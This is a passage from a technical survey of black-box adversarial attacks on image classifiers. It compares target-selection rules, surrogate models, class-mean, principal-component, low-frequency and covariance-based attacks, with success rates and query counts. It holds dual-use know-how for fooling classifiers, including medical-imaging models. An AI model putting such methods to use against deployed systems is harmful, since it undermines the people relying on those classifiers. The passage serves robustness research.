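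SimBA would keep any of the three changes, because each lowers the probability of dog. Change A lowers it most, but dog's lead over the strongest wrong class grows from 0.10 to 0.13. Change B lowers it least, but is the only one that changes the label.

The margin rises after change A and falls after B and C, so an attack that uses margin loss would reject A and keep B or C. After C, the most probable wrong class is horse instead of cat, so the attack computes the next margin against horse. An attack that always targets cat would reject C because it lowers cat's probability.

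### Committing to a target early

Tariolle and Yger's method, Opportunistic Target Selection (OTS), adds a target to an existing untargeted attack:

1. Run the untargeted attack for a small number of iterations.
2. Find the wrong class that now has the highest probability.
3. Continue the same attack, but keep changes that raise this class's probability. Stop when the image gets any wrong label or the iterations run out.

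In the main experiments, the attack waited until the same wrong class had led for several accepted changes in a row (10 for SimBA, 8 for Square Attack), then kept that class as its target for the rest of the run. Half of the SimBA runs had a target within about 13 iterations, and half of the Square Attack runs within 141. Switching to a target after a fixed number of iterations worked just as well for any number from 5 to 500, so the paper recommends that simpler version.

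The OTS experiments covered five ImageNet classifiers, one of them a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), and three score-based attacks: SimBA, Square Attack with cross-entropy loss, and Bandits, which estimates gradients from queries and prior assumptions about the gradients. Each attack ran on 100 images per classifier in three modes: untargeted, with OTS, and with an "oracle" target. The oracle target is the class that the untargeted attack eventually reached from the same random seed, which a real attacker couldn't know in advance. All 4,500 runs used an L∞ budget of 8/255. SimBA and Square Attack had up to 10,000 iterations and Bandits up to 5,000. An iteration takes one query, except in SimBA, where it averages about 1.5.

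The table gives success rates in per cent. Square Attack used cross-entropy loss throughout.

| Attack and mode | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, untargeted | 77 | 85 | 84 | 43 | 46 |
| SimBA, OTS | 78 | 90 | 85 | 70 | 52 |
| SimBA, oracle | 78 | 93 | 89 | 70 | 51 |
| Square Attack, untargeted | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 100 |
| Square Attack, OTS | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
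| Square Attack, oracle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Bandits, untargeted | 47 | 37 | 49 | 25 | 28 |
| Bandits, OTS | 46 | 35 | 41 | 24 | 24 |
| Bandits, oracle | 47 | 33 | 43 | 25 | 25 |

OTS did about as well as the oracle, but most of its improvement over the untargeted attack came from ResNet-50. With SimBA, OTS fooled the five classifiers on 40 more images in total, 27 of them on ResNet-50. With Square Attack, all 13 extra successes were on ResNet-50, since the untargeted attack already had a 100% success rate on the other four classifiers. The improvement on ResNet-50 was statistically significant with each of five random seeds.

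Tariolle and Yger suggest that a target helps most when the attack is difficult. Their data support this only weakly, since difficulty explains 3.6% of the variation in the number of iterations saved. The vision transformer was almost as hard for SimBA as ResNet-50, but OTS added only six successes against the transformer.

OTS also reduced the number of iterations more for Square Attack than for SimBA. If a failed run counts as using all its allowed iterations, OTS reduced the average for Square Attack from 1,076 iterations to 759, mainly by turning failures into successes. For SimBA, the average fell by only about 5%, from 5,426 to 5,164.

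### Attacks that don't need a target

OTS did not help Bandits, whose overall success rate fell from 37% to 34%. Tariolle and Yger attribute this to the estimated gradient already giving the attack a consistent direction.

Square Attack with margin loss didn't benefit from OTS either. On ResNet-50 with up to 15,000 iterations, OTS raised the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 98.0% with cross-entropy, but left it at 98.7% with margin loss. Margin loss without OTS was also faster than cross-entropy with OTS, averaging 1,453 iterations against 1,791. Fixing a target early therefore seems to substitute for what margin loss does at every step.

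SimBA reads the class probabilities at every step, and these are enough to calculate the margin. This weakens Tariolle and Yger's argument that OTS is still useful because it needs only one ranking of the classes, whereas margin loss needs logits throughout the attack. An attacker could make SimBA keep only changes that lower the margin. Tariolle and Yger don't test this version, which might do as well as OTS or better.

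They also measured how the target affects the direction of SimBA's perturbations on ResNet-50. The average cosine similarity to the perturbation from an attack targeting the oracle class was only 0.17 for the untargeted attack, compared with 0.87 for OTS. The reference perturbation also came from a targeted attack, which explains some of the difference, but the untargeted attack clearly moved in a very different direction.

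### A random target is worse than none

When Tariolle and Yger gave each attack on ResNet-50 a random wrong class as its target, SimBA succeeded 14% of the time and Square Attack 53%. The untargeted versions succeeded 43% and 81% of the time. Aiming at a poorly chosen class therefore lowers an attack's success rate.

Targeting the unaltered image's runner-up class worked almost as well as targeting the class OTS chose. SimBA succeeded on 79% of images with the runner-up and 80% with OTS, while Square Attack succeeded on 96% with either. These rates are higher than those in the table, presumably because the attacks had more iterations. Square Attack reached 99% when it ran for five iterations before choosing a target, but three extra successes in 100 images could be due to chance.

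The SimBA result isn't surprising, because OTS chose the clean image's runner-up in every SimBA run. Slight changes to a few frequency patterns didn't alter the ranking, so one query on the clean image gives a SimBA attacker nearly all the benefit of OTS. Square Attack's random patches disturb the image more, and OTS chose the clean image's runner-up in 64% of its runs.

The target class doesn't have to be the best one. SimBA and Square Attack chose the oracle class in only about 35% to 75% of runs, depending on the network, but succeeded about as often as they did with the oracle class. Several of the leading wrong classes must be close enough to work as targets.

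On two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the choice between untargeted, OTS and oracle attacks made no significant difference. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of images and Square Attack on 56% to 70%. On the larger network, most images were either misclassified within 100 iterations or never, so a better target could have helped on only a few. With only 50 images, the test could have missed a small benefit, but not one as large as SimBA gained on the ordinary ResNet-50.

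### When the runner-up is not the closest class

A high score doesn't guarantee that a class's boundary is close. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, estimate the L2 distance from an image to its boundary with class $k$ as

$$\frac{\phi_y(x) - \phi_k(x)}{\|\nabla\phi_y(x) - \nabla\phi_k(x)\|_2}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a small perturbation can close it. Suppose cat's logit is 2 below dog's and the gap closes at a rate of 4 per unit of distance, so the boundary with cat is about 0.5 away. If horse's logit is 3 below dog's but the gap closes at a rate of 10, the boundary with horse is only about 0.3 away, even though cat has the second-highest logit. The formula is exact for two classes of a linear classifier and approximate for a neural network.

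Melamed and colleagues used this estimate to choose nine targets per image for a white-box attack. They compared it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks whose targeted members aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Their attack succeeded on two ImageNet photographs where AutoAttack failed, by aiming at classes ranked 18th and 52nd. But such cases are rare. Across nine adversarially trained networks, their method reduced accuracy under attack by at most 0.07 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. Since both methods tried nine targets, the comparison doesn't show how often the runner-up alone is the best choice.

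A black-box attacker could estimate the denominator with finite differences, since each query returns every class's score. On CIFAR-10 this would take 6,144 queries per image, which is hard to justify when finding the runner-up class takes one query.

Adversarial images also tend to be assigned to classes that the victim ranked highly for the original image when the attacker has no access to the victim's scores. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) made adversarial images on one network and examined about 289,000 cases in which the images fooled another. In 59.6% of these cases, the fooled network gave the image one of the two wrong labels it had ranked highest for the original. In 71.1%, the label was among the top four wrong labels.

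Many of these labels are only slightly wrong. When the original image showed a canine, the new label was a different canine 84.6% of the time. An attacker who aims at the runner-up class may therefore change the label from one dog breed to another, which counts as an untargeted success but probably does little harm. An attacker who needs a harmful mistake may have to choose a more difficult target.

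### How much harder is a hard target?

How many extra queries a hard target requires depends on what the attacker has besides query access. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) introduces BASES, an attack that computes each perturbation on up to 20 surrogate models and uses queries only to adjust the weight of each surrogate. The paper compares targets by attacking a DenseNet-121 network on 100 ImageNet images, where an attack succeeds only if the network gives the image the target label.

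| Target | Average probability before the attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.08 | 100% | 1.02 |
| Target supplied with the 2017 NeurIPS competition images | 0.000009 | 100% | 1.64 |
| Lowest-scoring class | 0.00000002 | 97% | 2.20 |

In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, even the least likely class took only about one extra query on average. This looks very different from SimBA's 14% with random targets. SimBA has to find a useful direction by trial and error, while surrogates supply gradients towards any class. The surrogate attack's perturbation budget of 16/255 was also twice Tariolle and Yger's, which must have made difficult targets easier to reach.

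Even with a surrogate, some target classes are harder to reach than others. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a transfer attack on CIFAR-100 that makes one reusable perturbation for each target class. Against a ResNet, it succeeded 95.3% of the time when the target was "bicycle" but only 14.6% when it was "road". Against the four other networks tested, it succeeded at least 85% of the time for "bicycle" and at most 26.5% for "road".

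The paper suggests that classifiers recognise some classes by colour or other broad features that adversarial perturbations can't easily reproduce. Class means preserve these features. If this explanation is right, a class-mean perturbation towards "road" could shift the image towards the right colours but still be too small to make the network classify it as a road.

### Pairs that are harder in one direction

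How hard a target class is to reach also depends on the image's original class. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with an attack that changes one pixel to any colour. The attack starts with several hundred candidates, each with a pixel position and a colour. It repeatedly combines candidates into new ones and keeps those that give the target class a higher probability. They ran the attack on every image towards each of the nine wrong classes and counted the successes for each pair of original and target classes.

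The attack turned cats into dogs much more easily than into automobiles. Most pairs of classes were about equally easy in both directions, with some exceptions. For example, the attack often turned ships into airplanes but rarely turned airplanes into ships. This can happen if the ship images lie close to the boundary and the airplane images lie further away.

In their first set of experiments, on a noisier version of CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues found that these exceptions differed from network to network. The asymmetry therefore can't be due to the images alone, and seems to depend at least partly on where each network's decision boundaries lie.

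The attack itself can also create an asymmetry. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes a white-box attack on MNIST that turns chosen pixels fully white, two at a time. In its experiments, 1s and 7s were easy to turn into other digits, but other digits were hard to turn into 1s or 7s. The pattern was reversed for 0s and 8s. One likely reason is that the attack could only brighten pixels, which can add strokes that make a 1 look more like an 8 but can't remove the loops of an 8. The class-mean attack can also darken pixels, so the same pairs of digits may not be hard for it.

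Other MNIST experiments give different lists of hard targets. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) also reports that 8 is an easy target, but its attack turned 1s into 0s only 0.1% of the time. The UPSET network was also less effective with 0 as the target. An attacker can't safely assume that a target easy for one attack will be easy for another.

### Does drift matter with ten classes?

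Nobody appears to have tested OTS on a dataset with ten classes. Tariolle and Yger used only ImageNet, and they suggest CIFAR-10 as a next step because the benefit may be smaller there.

Lowering the true class's probability is guaranteed to change the label much sooner on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, than on a dataset with 1,000. Suppose an attack has lowered that probability to 0.05. With ten classes, the other nine share 0.95, so at least one of them must have a probability of 0.105 or more, and the label must already be wrong. With 1,000 classes, the other 999 could have less than 0.001 each, and the true class would still be far ahead.

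The closest evidence comes from Su and colleagues' tests on the original CIFAR-10 images. When the one-pixel attack only lowered the true class's probability, it fooled the three networks on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of images. When they tried all nine target classes and counted success on any of them, the rates were 22.7%, 32.0% and 30.3%. Trying every target had no clear advantage, which suggests that drift wasn't a serious problem. But the two tests used different samples and search settings, and a one-pixel attack may behave differently from one that changes the whole image.

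The poor results for cross-entropy in the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiments don't settle the question either, because rounded probabilities, not drift, caused much of that weakness.

### Would a better target help the class-mean attack?

The class-pair maps give some support to the nearest-mean rule. If cats are generally easy to turn into dogs, using one target for all cats is reasonable. However, the distance between two means is the same in both directions, so it can't reflect a pair such as ship and airplane that is easy in only one direction. It also can't identify the cat images whose runner-up class is frog.

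A poor target could hurt the class-mean attack more than it hurts SimBA. SimBA uses the target only to decide which changes to keep, while the class-mean attack builds its entire perturbation from the target and gets no feedback. But SimBA's drop to 14% came from random targets among 999 wrong classes, most of which probably had little to do with the image. A random target from only nine wrong classes is less likely to be so bad.

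An attacker who can make one query could replace the nearest-mean target with the class the model ranks second for that image and leave the rest of the attack unchanged. Nobody appears to have tried this. It might help on MNIST, where the perturbation steers digits towards the chosen class. It is less promising on CIFAR-10, where Bhagoji and colleagues found that the classifier assigned perturbed images to a randomly chosen target class about as often as it would assign unaltered ones. This suggests a problem with the direction of the perturbation, which a better target may not fix.

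A simple experiment could show whether the attack fails because of its choice of target or because of the class means themselves. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) recommends testing attacks with a random target and also with every possible target, to find the easiest and the hardest. For the class-mean attack on CIFAR-10, testing every target would take only nine perturbed versions of each image. The share of correctly classified images for which at least one version fools the classifier is the highest success rate that any rule for choosing a single target could achieve. If that share is only a few per cent, replacing the nearest-mean rule would not make the attack succeed. If it is much higher, the class means do contain useful directions, and the attack has been choosing the wrong ones.

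## What else can an attacker do with images from the dataset?

Averaging the images in a class loses the relations between pixels and blurs any detail whose position varies between images. An attacker who has the images can use them better, most obviously by training a surrogate model on them.

### Surrogate models

Bhagoji and colleagues tested attacks using surrogate models against the same networks and at the same budgets as the class-mean attack. Their main surrogates were Model B for MNIST and Resnet-28-10 for CIFAR-10. They computed each perturbation from the surrogate's gradient, in one large step or many small ones, and submitted the perturbed image to the victim, a different network.

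The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent. Single steps use margin loss and repeated steps use cross-entropy because each loss worked better in that setting.

| Victim | Clean error | Surrogate, one step | Surrogate, repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Model A | 0.8 | 80.8 | 89.8 |
| MNIST, Model C | under 1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| MNIST, Model D | 2.8 | 87.6 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Resnet-32 | 7.6 | 76.6 | 99.0 |
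| CIFAR-10, simple network | 18.6 | 37.7 | 33.7 |

The class-mean attack hardly raised Resnet-32's error rate, but the surrogate attack fooled the network on 99% of images without querying it. So the CIFAR-10 images contain enough information for a zero-query attack, but averaging them removes that information.

A surrogate has two advantages over a pair of means. Its gradient gives a separate direction for each image, and it learns how pixels vary together. In the Gaussian model, the best classifier's weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. Training on individual images pushes a classifier towards weights like these, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate $\Sigma$, which has about 4.7 million distinct entries for CIFAR-10.

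An attacker could also estimate $\Sigma$ and use the signs of $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ directly, which amounts to a very simple linear surrogate. Bhagoji and colleagues didn't try this, but it would show how much of the class-mean attack's failure comes from ignoring correlations between pixels.

The last advantage is that a surrogate may learn to rely on the same features as the victim. In one of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' artificial datasets, an attacker couldn't have told from the class means which of two directions a network would use. But the direction didn't depend on the network's starting weights, so an attacker who trained a second network in the same way would probably have found it.

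### Why the surrogate should resemble the victim

This last advantage depends on how similar the two networks are. Resnet-28-10 and Resnet-32 are both residual networks, but the simple CIFAR-10 network has a different design, and the surrogate attack added only 15 to 19 percentage points to its clean error. The attack was weaker because the surrogate's gradient pointed in a different direction, not because the simple network is robust. One step along the simple network's own gradient fooled it on 93.9% of images. The surrogate still did much better than the class means, which added 1.7 points.

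Repeated steps raised the success rate on Models A and C and on Resnet-32, but lowered it on Model D and the simple network. One possible reason is that each extra step follows the surrogate's gradient more closely, including details that a dissimilar victim's gradient lacks. Another possible reason is that the repeated-step perturbations were smaller, with an average L2 length of 4.75 on MNIST compared with 6.3 for a single step. Model D is so sensitive to perturbation size that random noise fooled it on 38.5% of images.

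Model D is also the only victim where the class-mean attack beat the surrogate attack, 97.1% to 87.6%. The gap was wider for targeted attacks, 59.8% to 36.4%. Model D has no convolutional layers, while the surrogate, Model B, has three, so the surrogate attack probably relied on patterns that don't affect D's output. Class means avoid this problem because they don't come from a network.

Targeted transfer is generally harder. The best targeted rate was 54.5% on Model A, 80.3% on Resnet-32, and 5.9% on the simple network, where unaltered images would score about 2.1%.

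An attacker who doesn't know the victim's design can add up the losses of several surrogates and follow the gradient of the total, but more surrogates are not always better. Against Model A, adding Model C to Model B raised the success rate of repeated margin-loss steps from 88.5% to 97.1%. Adding Model D as well lowered it to 94.4%, and with cross-entropy, adding D lowered the rate from 95.0% to 73.5%. A and C have nearly the same layout, while D's gradients probably push the perturbation in a direction that doesn't affect A.

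These tests favor the attacker because the surrogate and victim models were trained on the same images. Adversarial training also stops most of these attacks. The best single-surrogate attack succeeded on at most 16.5% of images against the defended versions of Model A. It reached 23.2% against Resnet-32 with iterative adversarial training, only slightly above that model's 20.9% error rate on clean images.

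### Training a generator on two kinds of surrogate

The similarity problem is worse now that many classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare every patch with every other. In *Latent Danger Zone*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to cover both convolutional networks and vision transformers. They use white-box attacks on one surrogate of each kind, VGG-16 and a vision transformer, to make adversarial images. They also extract a map of the image regions that most influence each surrogate's prediction, and merge the two maps. They then use the adversarial images and merged maps to train a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The model learns to concentrate its changes in regions that matter to both surrogates.

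The attack itself does query the victim. It works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent representation, and a decoder turns this back into pixels. The attacker generates several candidates at each step, submits them to the victim, and keeps the one that comes closest to changing the label. A second search then adjusts the best candidate one channel at a time.

Li and colleagues say that the attack often needs just one query, which seems inconsistent with testing several candidates per step. Their pseudocode gives a different procedure, which uses surrogates to choose each change and queries the victim only to check the label. The perturbation limit is also unclear. They cap the change to the latent representation at 16/255, but a small latent change can become a larger pixel change after decoding, so this isn't the L∞ budget used in other attacks.

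According to one theorem, guidance from both surrogates transfers at least as well as guidance from one. The argument for it is informal and assumes that the two networks are sensitive to the same regions. This may often be true of photographs with one clear subject, but knowing the sensitive regions doesn't tell the attacker which way to change the pixels there.

### Sensitive pixels from the dataset alone

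The same objection applies to a method from Zhao and co-authors (2026), who search the dataset for sensitive pixel locations without querying the victim, then use them to build adversarial images. Their motivating case is medical imaging, where developers often train on public datasets that an attacker can also download. They report results comparable to those of particle swarm optimisation.

If this result holds, it would save a lot of computing time. But particle swarm optimisation is a weak baseline, since it was the slowest and least successful of the repeated-step attacks in the 2017 MNIST comparison.

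An attacker who knows exactly which pixels to change must still decide whether to brighten or darken each one. For 20 greyscale pixels, there are about a million combinations. The attacker can use the class means to choose one, but that choice can be wrong when pixels are correlated. Scoring pixels one at a time would also miss patterns like the exclusive-or that Tramèr and colleagues added to MNIST. Medical scans may be easier to attack this way because they are roughly aligned.

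### Principal components as search directions

An attacker who can query the victim classifier needs the data only to choose which directions to measure. The classifier's answers show which way to move along each one.

Bhagoji and colleagues did this with the principal components of a set of images. Take the first $k$ components, $u_1, \ldots, u_k$, each of length 1. For each one, the attacker adds a little of it to the image, then subtracts a little, and compares the victim's margin loss $m$:

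$$\widehat{\nabla m}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{m(x + h\,u_i) - m(x - h\,u_i)}{2h}\; u_i$$

This is the finite-difference method with components in place of single pixels, and it takes $2k$ queries. The estimate contains only the part of the gradient that lies along the chosen components.

On Model A, an attack using 100 components and one step succeeded 88.1% of the time with 200 queries. Measuring every pixel raised the success rate to 92.9% but took 1,568 queries. Random groups of eight pixels, which require no data, gave 61.5% with 196 queries, so knowing the dataset raised the success rate by about 27 percentage points for a similar number of queries.

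On Resnet-32, using components gave no advantage over random groups. The attack succeeded on 66.9% of images with 400 components and 800 queries, and on 66.8% with random groups and 768 queries.

The two-pixel example from the Gaussian model suggests why. Its first component brightens both pixels, and its second brightens one while darkening the other. An attacker who measures only the first component gets the class-mean perturbation, which has 16% of the best possible effect, while one who measures only the second gets exactly the best perturbation. Ranking components by how much the images vary along them can therefore put the useful ones last.

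CIFAR-10 seems to have some of this problem. Prach and Lampert found that a standard network could still reach about 85% accuracy on images with their first 512 components removed, so the first 400 must leave out much of what such a network can use. On MNIST, where networks respond mostly to smooth changes, the leading components are a better guide to what the networks use.

Repeated steps shrink the difference in success rate between components and random groups. With roughly 8,000 queries, components succeeded on 99.9% of images for Model A and random groups on 98.4%. For Resnet-32, the rates were 98% and 99%, but the perturbations were much longer with components (140.7) than with random groups (80.5). The attacker draws new random groups at every step but keeps the same components, so an attack with components never measures any part of the gradient outside them. Components did help against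 Model A with standard adversarial training, where they succeeded on 50.7% of images and random groups on 27.5%.

### Smooth patterns

An attacker who has no images from the victim's dataset can get a similar benefit from knowing that photographs are mostly smooth. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) restricts two existing attacks to low-frequency patterns. JPEG compression also relies on this smoothness when it discards much of a picture's high-frequency detail, which people barely notice.

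A simple linear model shows when this restriction pays off. Suppose the full space has $d$ dimensions, the low-frequency part has $d'$, and a share $q$ of the gradient's squared length lies in that part. A random direction from the full space has a typical alignment of $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the gradient, and a random low-frequency direction has $\sqrt{q/d'}$. The restriction therefore improves the alignment by a factor of

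$$\sqrt{\frac{q\,d}{d'}}$$

It helps whenever the low frequencies hold more than their proportional share of the gradient.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger's experiments allow a rough estimate of $q$. They ran a white-box attack on a ResNet-50, first using all 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet photograph and then only the 2,352 lowest-frequency ones (1 in 64). The restricted attack still fooled the network on every image, but its mean squared change was 2.5 times as large. In the linear model, that ratio equals $1/q$, so about 40% of the gradient's squared length lies in 1/64 of the dimensions, and a random low-frequency direction should be about five times as well aligned with the gradient as an unrestricted one. Restricting the attack further made it less reliable. It succeeded on 95.5% of images with 588 dimensions and on only 56% with 147.

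When the Boundary Attack was modified to use smooth, low-frequency patterns, its median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128. The patterns may account for only a factor of 1.8, because the modified attack also makes one query per round instead of two, which could by itself halve the median to 2,010. The other attack, NES, had no such change in queries per round. When it aimed at a random class, its median fell from 22,389 queries to 12,444, also a factor of 1.8.

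Low-frequency perturbations also survive some defences. When the victim compressed each image as a JPEG or reduced its number of brightness levels, the ordinary Boundary Attack made no progress. The low-frequency version still shrank its perturbations to an average size that the researchers considered imperceptible, though this took 30,000 queries.

All of these tests used ImageNet. The savings would probably be smaller on CIFAR-10, because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the distance to the decision boundary depends much less on frequency there.

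### How neighbouring gradients vary together

The gradient of the victim's loss tends to be smooth, as images are, so if brightening one pixel raises the loss, brightening the pixel next to it often does too. Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020), in *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, measured this on MNIST and ImageNet and used it in an attack.

The attacker treats the gradient as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and inverse covariance $\Lambda$. A full matrix for ImageNet would have billions of entries, but this model has only three or four free parameters because it assumes that the same relations hold everywhere in the image. For example, all pixels share one parameter, and all pairs of neighbouring pixels share another. The attacker estimates the parameters once per victim, from 10 images with 10 random changes to each.

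To attack a new image, the attacker tests a number of smooth wave patterns and records how much the loss changes after each. With the patterns as the rows of a matrix $X$, the changes in loss as a list $L$, and $\sigma^2$ for the measurement noise, the best estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g = \left(\Lambda + \frac{X^{\top}X}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{X^{\top}L}{\sigma^2}$$

The queries move the estimate towards the attacker's measurements, and $\Lambda$ moves it towards typical gradients. The attacker then takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ along the signs of $\hat g$.

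The table compares this attack with three others on ImageNet, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and at most 1,000 queries per image. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack. Parsimonious treats the choice of signs as a combinatorial search.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 72.5%, 453 | 55.7%, 464 | 45.0%, 448 |
| NES with smooth waves | 84.4%, 395 | 70.5%, 406 | 53.6%, 418 |
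| Parsimonious | 99.1%, 165 | 97.3%, 179 | 79.9%, 254 |
| Covariance model | 95.2%, 57 | 92.0%, 84 | 75.0%, 170 |

The first two rows show the benefit of better directions alone, since the attack is otherwise the same. The covariance model uses the fewest queries but fails more often than Parsimonious. If every failure is counted as 1,000 queries, the full budget, the averages on ResNet-50 become 157 for the covariance model and 201 for Parsimonious, which is a much smaller lead. Sahu and colleagues found that Parsimonious overtakes the covariance model once the budget exceeds about 450 queries.

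The covariance in this attack describes the victim's gradients, not the pixels of the images. The attacker needs only a few photographs, because most of the useful information comes from the victim's outputs. On MNIST, the attack overtook a white-box gradient step after about 75 queries when the covariance included correlations between neighbouring gradients, but it never matched that step when those correlations were assumed to be zero.

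### One image of the target class

None of these methods uses the labels of the attacker's images to choose a direction. The labels are more useful when the attacker needs one particular class and the victim returns only its predicted label. A random direction will then rarely lead to that class, and when it doesn't, the attacker learns only that the attempt failed.

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, start from a real image of the target class. Call the image under attack $x$ and the reference image $x_t$. The attacker takes the signs of their difference and looks for a radius $r$ at which the victim gives the target label to

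$$x + r \cdot \mathrm{sign}(x_t - x)$$

This has the same form as the class-mean attack, with two actual images in place of the two means.

To test whether the reference's class matters, they took 5,000 images from each of three datasets, drew a target class at random for each, and tried 200 radii between 0 and 1. The table shows how often the line reached the target class at any of these radii.

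| Dataset and network | Reference from a non-target class | Reference from the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.5% | 10.1% |

A target-class image is the better guide, and its advantage grows with the number of classes. But these figures aren't attack success rates. A radius of 1 turns every pixel value fully on or off, so many of these lines may reach the target class only after the original picture has disappeared. The attacker still has to reduce the radius to the budget by flipping the signs of blocks of pixels and keeping each flip that shortens the distance to the target class.

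The difference between two real images contains the difference between the class means and a lot besides:

$$x_t - x = (\mu_t - \mu_o) + (x_t - \mu_t) - (x - \mu_o)$$

The last two terms are the two images' deviations from their class means, and for photographs they are usually much larger than the first term. Suppose a pixel's two class means differ by 0.05 and its values have a standard deviation of 0.25 within each class. If the values are roughly Gaussian, the difference between two random images, one from each class, has the same sign as the difference between the means only 56% of the time. Most of a reference direction therefore comes from the particular pair of images.

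The details that a reference image has beyond its class mean would be noise against a nearest-mean classifier. They may be useful against a neural network, because a real image has sharp outlines and the right relations between neighbouring pixels, and the victim model already gives it the target label, which a blurred mean might not get. But the reference image also has irrelevant features, such as its background, and taking the sign of each pixel difference exaggerates the faint ones. This is probably why most reference directions fail.

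An attacker can also try many directions. GuidedRay creates them by rotating, cropping or recolouring the reference image, or by adding noise to it, and uses one query to test each direction. It tests a point at the same L2 distance from the original image as the altered reference. If the classifier doesn't give that point a label the attacker wants, GuidedRay discards the direction. It starts refining the first direction that works.

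On CIFAR-10, a varied set of directions was more likely to include one that worked. Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 directions that differed only slightly from the first reference direction with sets that differed a lot. Individual directions worked about equally often, at 38% and 40%, but 27% of the similar sets contained no working direction, compared with 2% of the varied ones. If similar directions succeeded or failed independently, a set of 200 would essentially always contain one that worked, so they must tend to fail together.

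With one reference image and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay reached the target within the perturbation budget on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images, 30.4% of CIFAR-100 images and 40.2% of ImageNet images. The best of five earlier label-only attacks succeeded on 69.5%, 26.1% and 35.5%. The perturbation budget was 0.03 for both CIFAR datasets and 0.2 for ImageNet, or 51 out of 255, which is easy to see. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images, compared with 1.3% for the best earlier attack in that test.

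By itself, a single reference direction only modestly raised the success rate on CIFAR-100 of RayS, the older attack that GuidedRay uses for refinement. Most of GuidedRay's gain came from generating many directions and testing them on the victim model to discard the bad ones.

They report that 47.2% of unaltered reference directions on ImageNet pass the one-query test, which means that those directions reach the target class. This is puzzling because only 10.1% reached it at any radius in the earlier experiment. The two experiments may have handled out-of-range pixel values differently. Until someone explains the gap, the comparison between target-class and other references is safer to rely on than the absolute rates.

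More reference images raise the attack's success rate, especially on ImageNet, where using 30 raised it from 40.2% to 77.4%. On CIFAR-10, using ten raised it from 81.0% to 91.1%. GuidedRay keeps these images separate, so ten references give it ten starting points instead of the one it would get by averaging them.

Yuan and colleagues didn't test a class mean as the reference, but they could easily do so by replacing $x_t$ with $\mu_t$, scanning the same 200 radii and comparing the result with 38.7% on CIFAR-10. If the mean reached the target class less often than a single photograph, that would be direct evidence that averaging destroys something the network uses. If it did as well or better, the class-mean attack's poor results on CIFAR-10 would be due more to subtracting $\mu_o$ instead of the image itself, or to the small budget and lack of feedback.
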